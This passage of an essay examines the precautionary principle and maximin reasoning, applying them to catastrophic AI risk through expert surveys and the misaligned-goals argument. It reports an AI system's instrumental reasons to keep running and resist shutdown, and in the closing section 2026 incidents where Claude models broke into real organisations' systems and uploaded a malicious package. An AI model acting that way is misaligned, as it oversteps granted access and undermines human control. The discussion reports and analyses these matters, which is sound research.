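Sunstein rejects the view, which Friedman took from Savage, that everyone always assigns probabilities to events, on the grounds that their choices reveal them. He points out that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He doubts that anyone can give a narrower range than 0% to 100% for the chance that at least a hundred million people will be alive in 10,000 years.

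But he considered such cases "pretty rare" in regulation. Regulators often have records of similar events. When they don't, they may be able to assign probabilities to competing estimates, or at least give a range. In his 2007 book he suggested, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack might be above 0% but below 5%. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner disagreed about climate change, arguing that nobody could assign probabilities to its catastrophic scenarios. When the uncertainty is bounded, Sunstein recommended that planners consider a wide range of scenarios and choose policies that do well in most or all of them.

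This concession matters a great deal for the anti-catastrophe principle because the principle applies only where probabilities are unavailable. Where experts can give a range, break-even analysis or maxmin expected utility is a better guide than plain maximin. But a range is only as reliable as the evidence for it, and a precise-looking figure like "below 5%" can be a guess.

Sunstein thinks deep uncertainty may be real in some cases, including artificial intelligence. He asks whether the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. There are no recorded frequencies from which to estimate it, and he does not see what other basis there would be for a number. But he expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition that people care little about the gains does not hold.

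Sunstein concludes that no simple rule settles the hardest cases and that people must use judgement. He considers strong protective measures reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He names AI as one example but does not say what the measures should be. "If we end up taking too many precautions," he writes, "well, so be it." This is hard to reconcile with his own argument about budgets. Excess precautions are easy to accept when they cost a little money, but not when they use up resources a society needs for other dangers or deprive it of a cure for a common disease.

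### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues reach an equally cautious conclusion, but their argument does not depend on probabilities being unknown. They limit precaution to ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, such as human extinction. Where ruin is possible, they place the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action, "whether probabilities are uncertain or known". They leave local accidents, however serious, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

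Their main argument is that small risks of ruin add up. If an action carries a chance p of ruin and people repeat it n times, the chance that ruin occurs at some point is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a chance of one in 10,000 each time, this gives:

| Number of repetitions | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Extinction is permanent, unlike the losses of a gambler who can earn more money and play again. Taleb and colleagues add that the reasoning that makes one gamble with ruin seem reasonable also applies to the next, so people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. They also warn against taking comfort from the absence of past ruin, because evidence of ruin comes too late to act on.

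The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason to judge a policy of taking risks as a whole instead of one risk at a time. But the risk from a one-off decision does not compound, and repeated risks make ruin certain only if they do not shrink towards zero. If people learn from each attempt and halve the risk every time, starting from one in 10,000, the total chance of ruin stays below one in 5,000 however long they continue.

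Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an effectively infinite loss, because it lasts for all future time. Any chance of ruin above zero then carries an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This argument proves too much, because it gives a one in a trillion chance of ruin the same weight as a one in ten chance. They try to avoid paralysis by treating some natural dangers as having practically no probability, because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That helps with familiar hazards but not with new technologies, which have no such record. The claim that the loss is infinite is also doubtful, because humanity will not last forever whatever anyone does. If the loss is enormous but finite, a large enough benefit can justify a small enough chance of it, and break-even analysis applies again.

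### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

In his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman used a standard economic calculation to work out how much society should give up now to have a little more to consume in a warmer future, and got an infinite answer. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less, so its expected value depends heavily on the scenarios in which warming has made people very poor.

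Suppose that climate damage might halve consumption, halve it again, and so on. Under a formula that economists often use, each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. If there is a 90% chance of no loss, a 9% chance of one halving, a 0.9% chance of two and so on, the expected value of the dollar is

0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 4 + 0.009 × 16 + … = 1.5

The tail is thin enough that the worst scenarios add little. Now suppose that there is an even chance of no loss, and that each further halving is only half as likely as the one before:

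1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 16 + … = 0.5 + 1 + 2 + …

Each scenario now contributes more than the last, so the sum grows without limit. It would do so even if the first halving had a one-in-a-million chance, as long as each later halving was half as likely as the one before. Weitzman called his general result the dismal theorem. He argued that climate damage may well have such a tail, because people have no experience of warming on this scale and must estimate their uncertainty from limited data.

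Someone has to cap the loss, for instance by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, and the answer then depends largely on the cap. In the example, the sum is 31.5 if it stops when consumption has fallen to 1/32 of its normal level, and 1,023.5 if it stops at about 1/1,000. Weitzman therefore thought economists should be much less confident in cost-benefit analyses of climate policy that leave out the extremes, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on cutting emissions.

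Nordhaus replied, most fully in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He objected that a society with such preferences would pay an unlimited amount to reduce even a tiny chance of extinction, such as from an asteroid, and no society behaves that way. He also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including governments failing to change course as the damage became apparent.

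Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions about preferences as much as from the climate. But capping the loss does not remove Weitzman's practical difficulty, because two economists with equally defensible caps can still disagree by a factor of 30 about the value of precaution. There is also less reason to hope that governments will change course in time when damage lags years behind its cause, as it does with melting ice sheets.

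## Which worst cases count as credible

Extreme scenarios dominate the result of Weitzman's calculation despite their low probabilities. Maximin gives them even more influence because it ignores probability. Suppose a neighbour tells the farmer that millet roots might activate a soil fungus that would kill everyone in the district. The neighbour has no evidence for this, but nobody can prove it impossible.

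| | Drought | Rain | Millet wakes a fungus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant millet | 40 | 50 | −100,000 |
| Plant maize | 10 | 100 | 50 |

A farmer who follows maximin now plants maize. If another neighbour then imagines a slightly deadlier fungus that lives on maize, the farmer goes back to millet, so the choice of crop depends on who imagines the worst outcome. A farmer who maximises expected utility and puts the chance of the millet fungus at one in a trillion can ignore it, because it lowers the expected utility of planting millet by only a ten-millionth of a unit. People who use maximin therefore need a way to separate credible worst cases, which have enough support to count in the decision, from merely conceivable ones.

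Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, assessed maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and reached four conclusions. People must apply precaution symmetrically, by looking for the worst case of every option, including inaction. They must also be able to compare the value of outcomes to tell which is worst. The result depends on which scenarios they count as possible, because they have to exclude far-fetched ones and a principled cutoff is hard to find. It also depends on how they frame the decision, since cautious choices in each part can add up to recklessness overall.

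An invented example shows how this last problem arises. Two towns in the same valley each need a grain store. A store on the valley floor would lose 5 in a flood, and a store on the hillside would lose 6 in a wildfire. If each town follows maximin separately, both build on the valley floor, and together they would lose 10 in a flood. If they decided together, they could build one store in each place and lose at most 6 in either disaster alone.

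### A principle that turns on itself

In 2002, Manson described a "catastrophe principle" with no filter for credibility. Under this principle, the bare possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution against it. Manson compared the principle to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible consequences of unbelief are so terrible. As Turner and Hartzell explain, the standard objection is that there are many possible gods. One might reward people who believe only what the evidence supports and severely punish those who believe in order to protect themselves, so belief could lead to the suffering it was meant to avoid.

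Precautions can also conceivably lead to catastrophe. A ban on coal might cause a depression, which might bring a dictator to power, who might start a nuclear war. The catastrophe principle therefore counts against both banning coal and using it. Requiring that the precaution itself carry no conceivable risk of catastrophe does not help, because no precaution would qualify.

Turner and Hartzell accept this objection but also see a problem with the obvious fix, requiring some preliminary evidence of harm. Intuition is a poor substitute for evidence. People long assumed, for example, that forest fires always harm the environment, and ecologists now disagree. But if the standard of evidence is too high, the principle no longer applies to the scientifically uncertain cases it was meant for. They conclude that nobody can make a precautionary principle more precise without making it less plausible.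 That is a serious problem for a general principle, but less so for a regulator whose cases clearly meet or clearly fail the standard of evidence.

### Testing the filters on two threats

*Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) discusses two threats that make a good test of what counts as credible. One is the collapse of the marine part of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could eventually raise the sea by about 3.3 metres. The collapse would probably be irreversible once it began, and nobody knows exactly how much warming would start it. The other is serious damage to people's health from 5G phone networks, a fear that does not seem to have a credible scientific basis.

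The philosopher David Resnik proposed in 2003 judging threats by the criteria scientists apply to hypotheses, such as consistency, coherence and explanatory power. The threat from the ice sheet meets these criteria well. Much of the ice sheet rests on rock below sea level, where warm water can melt it from underneath, and this process also explains the retreat of glaciers that scientists already observe. The feared harm from 5G meets the criteria poorly, because the radio waves carry far too little energy to break chemical bonds and there is no pattern of illness that they would explain. But explanatory power is a harsh test for a danger that lies wholly in the future, since it has no effects yet to explain.

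Gardiner required that outcomes be "realistic" but had no principled test for this. His requirement gives the same verdicts only because most people already agree about these two threats.

In *What's the worst case?* (2010), the philosopher Gregor Betz asked how to justify claims about what is possible, including what the worst case is, when nobody can make reliable probabilistic predictions. On one definition he has discussed, a scenario is a serious possibility at a given time if it is consistent with everything people know then. Scientists may have shown that it is consistent, shown that it is not, or done neither. A physically sound model in which the ice sheet collapses is strong evidence of consistency. The test excludes the claim that 5G breaks DNA apart, which conflicts with known physics, but it is too weak to exclude the claim that 5G does harm by some unknown route. Betz once tried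 to decide which kind of possibility should guide policy, but in 2015 he called that a false choice. A follower of maximin still has to make it, because each scenario must be either included in the table or left out.

The credibility of a worst case has to be judged at a particular time, because it can change quickly. In 1969 the scientist F. J. Donahoe warned in *Nature* that polywater, an apparently new form of water, might convert the oceans into more of itself if it escaped from a laboratory. Several respected chemists believed in polywater at the time. Within a few years, others had shown that the samples were ordinary water with impurities.

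Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, asks instead whether a mere possibility is a reason for one choice over another. Almost any action could start a chain of events that ends in war, so that possibility is no objection to any action in particular. He proposes two tests. Under the test of alternative effects, a possibility does not count if the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters as much. Nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but it might also lead to implants that help disabled people to move again. Under the test of alternative causes, a possibility does not count if something similar is just as plausible without the action. Critics warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but so might any other technology that received the money instead. This test also applies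 to possible benefits. Nanotechnology might make it cheap to remove salt from seawater, but so might biotechnology.

A vague fear of 5G fails both tests. The network might just as plausibly save lives by carrying emergency calls, and the same fear applies to older phone networks. The collapse of the ice sheet passes both, because it is less plausible if emissions fall, and nobody has identified an equally grave disaster that further warming would prevent. But a detailed, baseless story about how one 5G frequency affects the heart would pass the test of alternative causes, because it would apply to nothing else.

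Hopster himself suggests combining several kinds of evidence by asking whether people understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, how far experts agree, whether the system is prone to surprises and whether anything similar has happened before. The ice sheet case does well on most of these questions, while the 5G case does well on none.

Hopster also requires people to apply the filter before they consider how bad the outcome would be. Many supporters of precaution hold that the worse a catastrophe would be, the less evidence they need to act. Without a minimum standard, someone could make the fear of 5G count as credible by supposing that it will kill billions. Hopster lets the stakes lower the standard of evidence only for threats that have already met the minimum. His filter is the most useful of them, but he does not say how to weigh its questions, so two careful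 people could give the same answers and still disagree about whether a threat is credible.

### Whose stakes set the standard?

If the standard of evidence depends on the stakes, someone has to judge how high the stakes are. Carter and Peterson argue in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that there is no neutral way to do this. Their example is a construction project in Alaska that might wipe out a species of salmon. An environmental agency considers that loss severe, so it would act on slight evidence. The construction company considers it minor and wants much stronger evidence.

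They argue against letting the most alarmed party set the standard, because somebody is alarmed by almost anything. They also argue against averaging everyone's view, because developers understate every danger and environmental agencies overstate it, so the average hardly changes with the real damage. Favouring different parties in different contexts is the remaining option, but it requires a further rule for choosing between them.

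In a later exchange, Carter and Peterson reject one way to avoid the problem, which is to use the same standard of evidence whatever the stakes. Their example is an experimental reactor whose meltdown would kill either ten people or ten billion. Surely weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping the reactor if ten billion lives are at stake than if ten are.

Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that conflicting interests are a problem for any rule that weighs costs and values, and that governments usually settle these conflicts through ordinary politics. Once a government has decided how bad it would be to lose the salmon, it doesn't also have to decide whose interests count. Carter and Peterson answer that their difficulty affects how to state the principle as well as how to apply it. They add that giving everyone equal weight in a democratic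 process amounts to taking the average again.

The objection holds for the salmon, since no standard there would be neutral between the agency and the company. It is much weaker for catastrophes. The average stays the same only if people's ratings do not respond to the damage, and a company that can accept the loss of a salmon species would rate ten billion deaths as much worse, since the dead would include its owners and customers.

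### Estimates that nobody trusts

Carter and Peterson also ask what to do with a low estimate that may be wrong. Suppose toxicologists put the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but are only 1% confident in that figure. Multiplying the two numbers to get one in 100 billion would be a mistake, because the substance would then seem safer the less anyone trusted the estimate.

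Steglich-Petersen would calculate the chance that the substance is safe, which falls as confidence falls. He defends this by noting that many versions of the precautionary principle require whoever proposes an activity to prove it safe. Carter and Peterson respond that a rule about who must provide the evidence does not settle how to combine the numbers. Hopster defends multiplication, provided people are already considering the worst realistic outcome. Doubts about the evidence for that outcome then make it less credible.

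The dispute arises because simple multiplication leaves out what happens if the estimate is wrong. If p is the estimate, c is the confidence in it and q is the chance of harm if it is wrong, then the overall chance is

c × p + (1 − c) × q

If q is one in 1,000 for the substance, the overall chance is also about one in 1,000, a million times higher than the toxicologists' estimate. Suppose instead that a model gives an 18% chance that the ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, people are 50% confident in the model, and they have no other reason to expect a collapse that soon. Then q is close to zero and the overall chance is about 9%, as Hopster's method implies. So Carter and Peterson's intuition is right when an estimate may understate a danger, and Hopster's when the estimate is the only evidence of one. The formula resolves the puzzle, but often nobody can estimate q.

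### Does every filter bring probability back?

People turn to maximin because they lack reliable probabilities, yet filtering out unrealistic threats seems to require some idea of what is likely. Hopster, following the philosopher Dominic Roser, argues that anyone with grounds for calling an outcome realistic has some evidence for it, and could express that evidence as a probability, even if only as a wide range such as 1% to 18%. Hopster therefore takes Gardiner's condition to mean that the probabilities are unclear, because without any probabilities, nobody could tell which threats were realistic.

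Betz and Hansson come closest to avoiding probability. Betz relies on consistency, which is not a matter of degree, and Hansson designed his tests to work even when nobody can say which of two possibilities is more plausible. But these filters do not exclude every detailed, baseless story, and a stricter filter would probably need a rough judgement of likelihood to do so.

This does not make maximin incoherent. People can know that a danger is not negligible without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 18%, much as they can tell a sack is too heavy to lift without weighing it. Regulators already make rough judgements of this kind when they ignore very small risks, such as a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion from certain food additives.

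However, a fixed cut-off can treat almost equally probable scenarios very differently. If scenarios below one in a million do not count, a scenario with a probability of 1.1 in a million can decide the whole choice, while one with a probability of 0.9 in a million has no influence. In reply to a similar complaint, Hopster says that the boundary may be vague but there are clear cases on either side. That is true, but it does not help with a threat near the boundary. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) objects that such cut-offs are arbitrary and that it is odd to dismiss an enormous danger merely because it is uncertain.

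Lowering the probability cut-off as the potential damage grows makes the cut-off less arbitrary, but it also makes the decision depend less on maximin. Suppose a threat to kill 1,000 people counts if its probability is at least one in 1,000, and a threat to kill a million counts if its probability is at least one in a million. Both cut-offs correspond to one expected death, so the filter selects threats by their expected loss.

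The same applies when people use a range of probabilities. If the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 0.001% and 10%, and the whole range is realistic, Hopster recommends planning for 10%. This is close to maxmin expected utility. If the catastrophe would cost 10,000, the expected loss at 10% is 1,000, so a precaution that removes the danger is worth buying for 500 but not for 2,000. Under plain maximin, almost any price below 10,000 would be acceptable, as with Bishop's condor.

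Filtering out worst cases that aren't credible narrows maximin's role. The principle is most defensible when there is enough evidence to show that a catastrophe is a real possibility, but not enough to set a useful upper limit on its probability.

### New technologies and unknown outcomes

A new technology has no record from which to derive that limit, and people easily mistake the lack of a bad record for a good one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives asbestos as an example of this mistake. The cancers asbestos causes often take decades to appear, so years of use without visible harm were weak evidence of safety.

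Even when harm would appear at once, a short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. A technology with a 26% chance of causing a disaster each year would still have about a one in 20 chance of going ten years without one. By the usual 95% standard, ten years without a disaster therefore rule out only annual chances above 26%. Even a thousand such years would rule out only annual chances above about 0.3%, which is still far too high for a disaster that could kill everyone.

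A lack of precedent is not evidence of danger. Hansson lists features that make unknown consequences more worrying, including novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. A new microbe released into the sea might have all three, while a new type of bridge is only novel. Regulators can reasonably demand more evidence that the microbe is safe, even if nobody can describe exactly what might go wrong.

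Rupert Read, who co-wrote Taleb's paper on ruin, goes further in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, and would avoid new forms of pollution even without any evidence that they are harmful. He denies that this obliges people to heed every crazy threat. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that every inquiry has to take some things for granted, such as that the earth has existed for more than fifty years. This rules out threats that contradict such certainties, but few far-fetched threats do, and the fear of 5G does not. His presumption against novelty is reasonable for a new industrial solvent if the familiar one is safe and works nearly as well. It is much less reasonable for a new vaccine in an epidemic, because Hansson's symmetry requirement means also counting the people who will die without it.

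Outcomes that nobody has thought of are even harder to deal with. Adding a column for "unknown catastrophe" to the table does not help, because every option could have one, and maximin would then rank all the options equally. People can still choose options that leave room to correct a mistake, such as testing the microbe in a sealed tank before releasing it into the sea. They can also study the technology further. Hopster points out that research is a sensible precaution when the findings are preliminary, but is unlikely to help soon when the uncertainty is inherent in the system, in which case the money may be better spent elsewhere.

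It is also hard to know when to stop investigating a possible harm. Munthe argues that if the harm is bad enough, there seems to be no limit to the time and money people should spend on investigating it. He proposes to limit the price of precaution, which includes the direct cost of research, any dangers the research creates and the benefits it delays. He suggests that people should accept a much higher price when they already have an option that is good enough. A country whose existing crops feed everyone can spend years studying a new one, but if harvests are failing, people die during each year of study, and waiting for evidence of a danger that nobody can yet describe is much harder to justify.

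## Whether advanced AI meets the conditions on uncertainty and harm

Gardiner's principle supports strong precautions against advanced AI only if nobody can give a reliable probability of catastrophe, the worst outcomes are unacceptable, the threat is realistic and the gains from running the risk matter little. Whether the first three conditions hold depends on the system. Researchers can test the models now in use. The next generation will probably resemble them, but with abilities that nobody has measured yet. No one has built a system that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything, so any claim about how such a system would behave is a prediction.

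### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about these predictions since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Of the respondents, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. On a related question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

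Superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate about world events in the past, have been less worried about AI than AI experts have. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants debated existential risks and tried to persuade one another. The 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave a median of 3%.

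The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The panel considered a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

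Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts rated risks in their own areas and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more if governments and companies took no further measures.

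| Source | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% (median) |
| 2022 tournament | 88 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 2022 tournament | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | Expert panel | Over 10% of people dead, by 2100 | 2% (median) |
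| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Expert panel | Over 10% of people dead, by 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts from a panel of 272 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The last figure is so high partly because Saeri and colleagues counted any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. They caution that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

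### Three ways to read the spread

Individual answers differ far more than these medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of researchers' answers in the 2023 survey ran from 0% to 70%. In the tournament, they ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding people who answered zero. Researchers at the leading AI companies disagree too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several personal estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% with no stated timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

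Perhaps there is no meaningful probability to find. Many people evidently have no stable estimate, since their answers depend on how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues asked another group of 661 researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the general case, yet the median answer was 10%, twice that for the general question. In a separate experiment, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events.

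Forecasters may still know something about how the risk compares under different conditions. Optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because society has less time to adapt. The median forecasts for both 2050 and 2100 were five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A regulator could use that comparison even if neither forecast is reliable by itself.

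Alternatively, a government might treat the answers as a range of probabilities. If the range is the researchers' 0% to 70%, a government following maxmin expected utility plans for 70%, which is not far from planning for the worst case. The medians in the table give a narrower range. A precaution that is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.1% is justified at every median, so the disagreement does not affect the decision. If the threshold is 4%, the precaution is justified at some medians and not at others. Both ranges describe what people believe, however, and the true chance could lie outside them.

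Averaging the estimates would produce a single number, but someone has to choose which kind of average to use and whose estimates to include. A precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10% would be justified by the 2023 survey's mean but not by its median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event averaged 50.5% on an adapted version of the same question. Giving that audience and the researchers surveyed in 2023 equal weight would produce an average of about 33%.

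Averages are most accurate when people make different mistakes, which cancel out. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because they were trained on much the same texts and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Human experts who have read the same few books about AI risk may also share mistakes, though probably to a lesser degree.

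For models now in use, the most reasonable reading is that the probability of catastrophe falls within a band. Testers can find out roughly what a model can do, and a model that cannot carry out a plan will not cause a catastrophe that way. The band is wider for the next generation, because forecasters also have to guess how much more capable it will be. The panel's median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Systems more capable than the best human experts come closest to deep uncertainty, because there is no record of how they behave and the estimates depend on arguments that competent people dispute.

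### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. Insurers count similar past events, and astronomers calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested theory. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. A forecaster's success with elections is little help, Narayanan and Kapoor argued, because nobody can measure skill at predicting an event this rare.

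Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. The first estimate implies about a 90% chance of surviving ten years, and the second implies 99.9%. Surviving the decade would therefore give people almost no evidence about which forecaster was right, even though the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) recommends resilience over restricting who may build or obtain powerful models. Resilience here means measures that help society withstand many kinds of harm, such as stronger cyber defences and incident reporting. Restrictions do needless harm if the danger turns out to be small, and concentrating the technology in a few organisations could make a failure worse.

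Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of probability estimates is persuasive for extinction. But Gardiner and Sunstein make the lack of a reliable probability a condition for precaution, so the criticism helps show that this condition is met. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also need to show that the threat is not credible or that the losses from restrictions would be too great. They do argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly and that people can keep control of it much as they have with other technologies.

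Resilience also works best when society can recover from the first failure and learn from it. Society can do that after a power cut caused by a model now in use, and perhaps after most accidents with the next generation of models. It cannot recover from extinction, so the case for relying on resilience is weakest for the systems that worry people most.

### How bad the worst outcomes could be

Human extinction is unacceptable by any ordinary standard, and so is a weapon that kills a million people. Many of the harms forecasters consider likely are much smaller. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The panellists most often expected such an event to involve cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure. Societies already tolerate losses of that size from storms and road traffic, so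 a high probability of such an event does not show that AI meets Rawls's condition on unacceptable outcomes.

The loss of human control is harder to classify. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) distinguish control from alignment, which means that a system acts as people intend. They consider the worst combination to be an extremely powerful, misaligned system that nobody can stop. An aligned system outside human control would still act for people's benefit, which they call far from ideal but not catastrophic. Others would find permanent dependence on such a system intolerable. Grace and colleagues asked about extinction and severe disempowerment together, so two researchers who answered 5% may have had very different futures in mind.

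Catastrophe could also arrive gradually. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system, with an accumulative one, in which many lesser harms weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares this with a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without visible trouble because they can borrow from each other, and then a single shock brings many down.

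Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle has a gap when small risks accumulate, because it does not specify whether a regulator should judge each AI system separately or the whole series. Suppose the principle applies when the chance of catastrophe is at least 1%, and each new AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The principle would not apply to any single system, but after 100 systems, the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe is about 9.5%. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will consider the whole series.

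The objection is sound, and it affects the condition on outcomes as much as the one on probability. A regulator who examines each model alone might find that none has an unacceptable worst case, and approve them all. Judging the whole programme would avoid this, but the regulator would then also have to count all its possible benefits. Models now in use meet the condition on outcomes mainly through a few kinds of misuse, such as help with making a pathogen. The next generation may meet it more widely. For systems more capable than the best experts, few people dispute that the worst outcomes would be unacceptable if they are possible.

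### The argument from misaligned goals

The best-known argument that catastrophes from advanced AI are possible starts with training. Developers train a system by rewarding good results rather than writing in its goals by hand, so it may learn a goal that earned rewards in training but differs from the one they intended. A system with almost any long-term goal has reason to gather resources and to keep running, since it can achieve little once it is switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. If the system is also much more capable than people, it may be able to overcome their resistance, even if it does not hate them.

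In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument for existential risk from AI to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways humanity might survive. A technical barrier could prevent extremely powerful AI, or people could stop its development, perhaps after a serious accident. If neither happens, the systems' goals might not lead them to destroy humanity. Failing that, people would need to reliably detect and disable dangerous systems for as long as such systems exist.

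Each of these four survival stories is a layer of protection, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, should put the chance of destruction at 6.25%. To bring that below 1%, they would have to give each layer about a 68% chance of holding.

| Chance that each layer holds if the earlier ones fail | Chance that all four fail |
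|---|---|
| 10% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 70% | 0.81% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

The calculation is useful because it makes confident optimists name the layers they trust. But it does not give a reliable probability, because nobody knows the inputs and the answer is extremely sensitive to them. Vredenburgh adds that the layers may not work as described if harm accumulates. For example, a technical barrier to more powerful AI would not stop existing systems from gradually weakening institutions.

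Critics say the argument does not show that powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. For example, a system has a reason to avoid being switched off in the middle of a calculation, but that does not by itself give it a reason to kill everyone. People might also be able to deter such a system. Cappelen and colleagues reply that humans may have no means of deterring AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that even nation states run a serious risk of causing an extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. The reply strengthens the case for danger at some point in a very long future much more than the case for danger in the next few years.

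Other critics think extinction risk from AI gets too much attention. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warn that a focus on extinction may keep society from dealing with AI's present dangers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints, including that people neglect discrimination, privacy and labour rights. This is a reasonable worry about priorities, but the risk of extinction could be real even if it distracts people from other problems.

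The argument from misaligned goals meets Hopster's proposed tests for credible threats better than the fear of 5G does, but less well than the collapse of an ice sheet. People can describe a mechanism, but experts are divided and nothing quite like it has happened before. Much of the argument also depends on capability. Models now in use probably could not overcome determined human resistance, but systems more capable than the best human experts might. The dispute about those systems is therefore mostly about what goals they would have and how they would pursue them. Researchers can look for early signs of such goals and behavior in existing models.

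### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The models were doing a standard security exercise that requires breaking into a machine on a network and retrieving secret information. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The incidents involved six runs and three models, according to TechSpot.

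In September Anthropic published an assessment that also covered a fourth incident. The company judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and agreed to let METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) summarises a separate case reported by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

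These incidents are good evidence that a model can continue a task despite signs that it should stop. They also show that containment can fail for a mundane reason without anyone noticing at the time. They are weak evidence that models develop dangerous goals of their own, since the testers had set the goal of breaking in and had removed the usual safeguards. In the July review, the behaviour occurred in about one run in 23,500, a frequency that applies only to similar models in similar tests.

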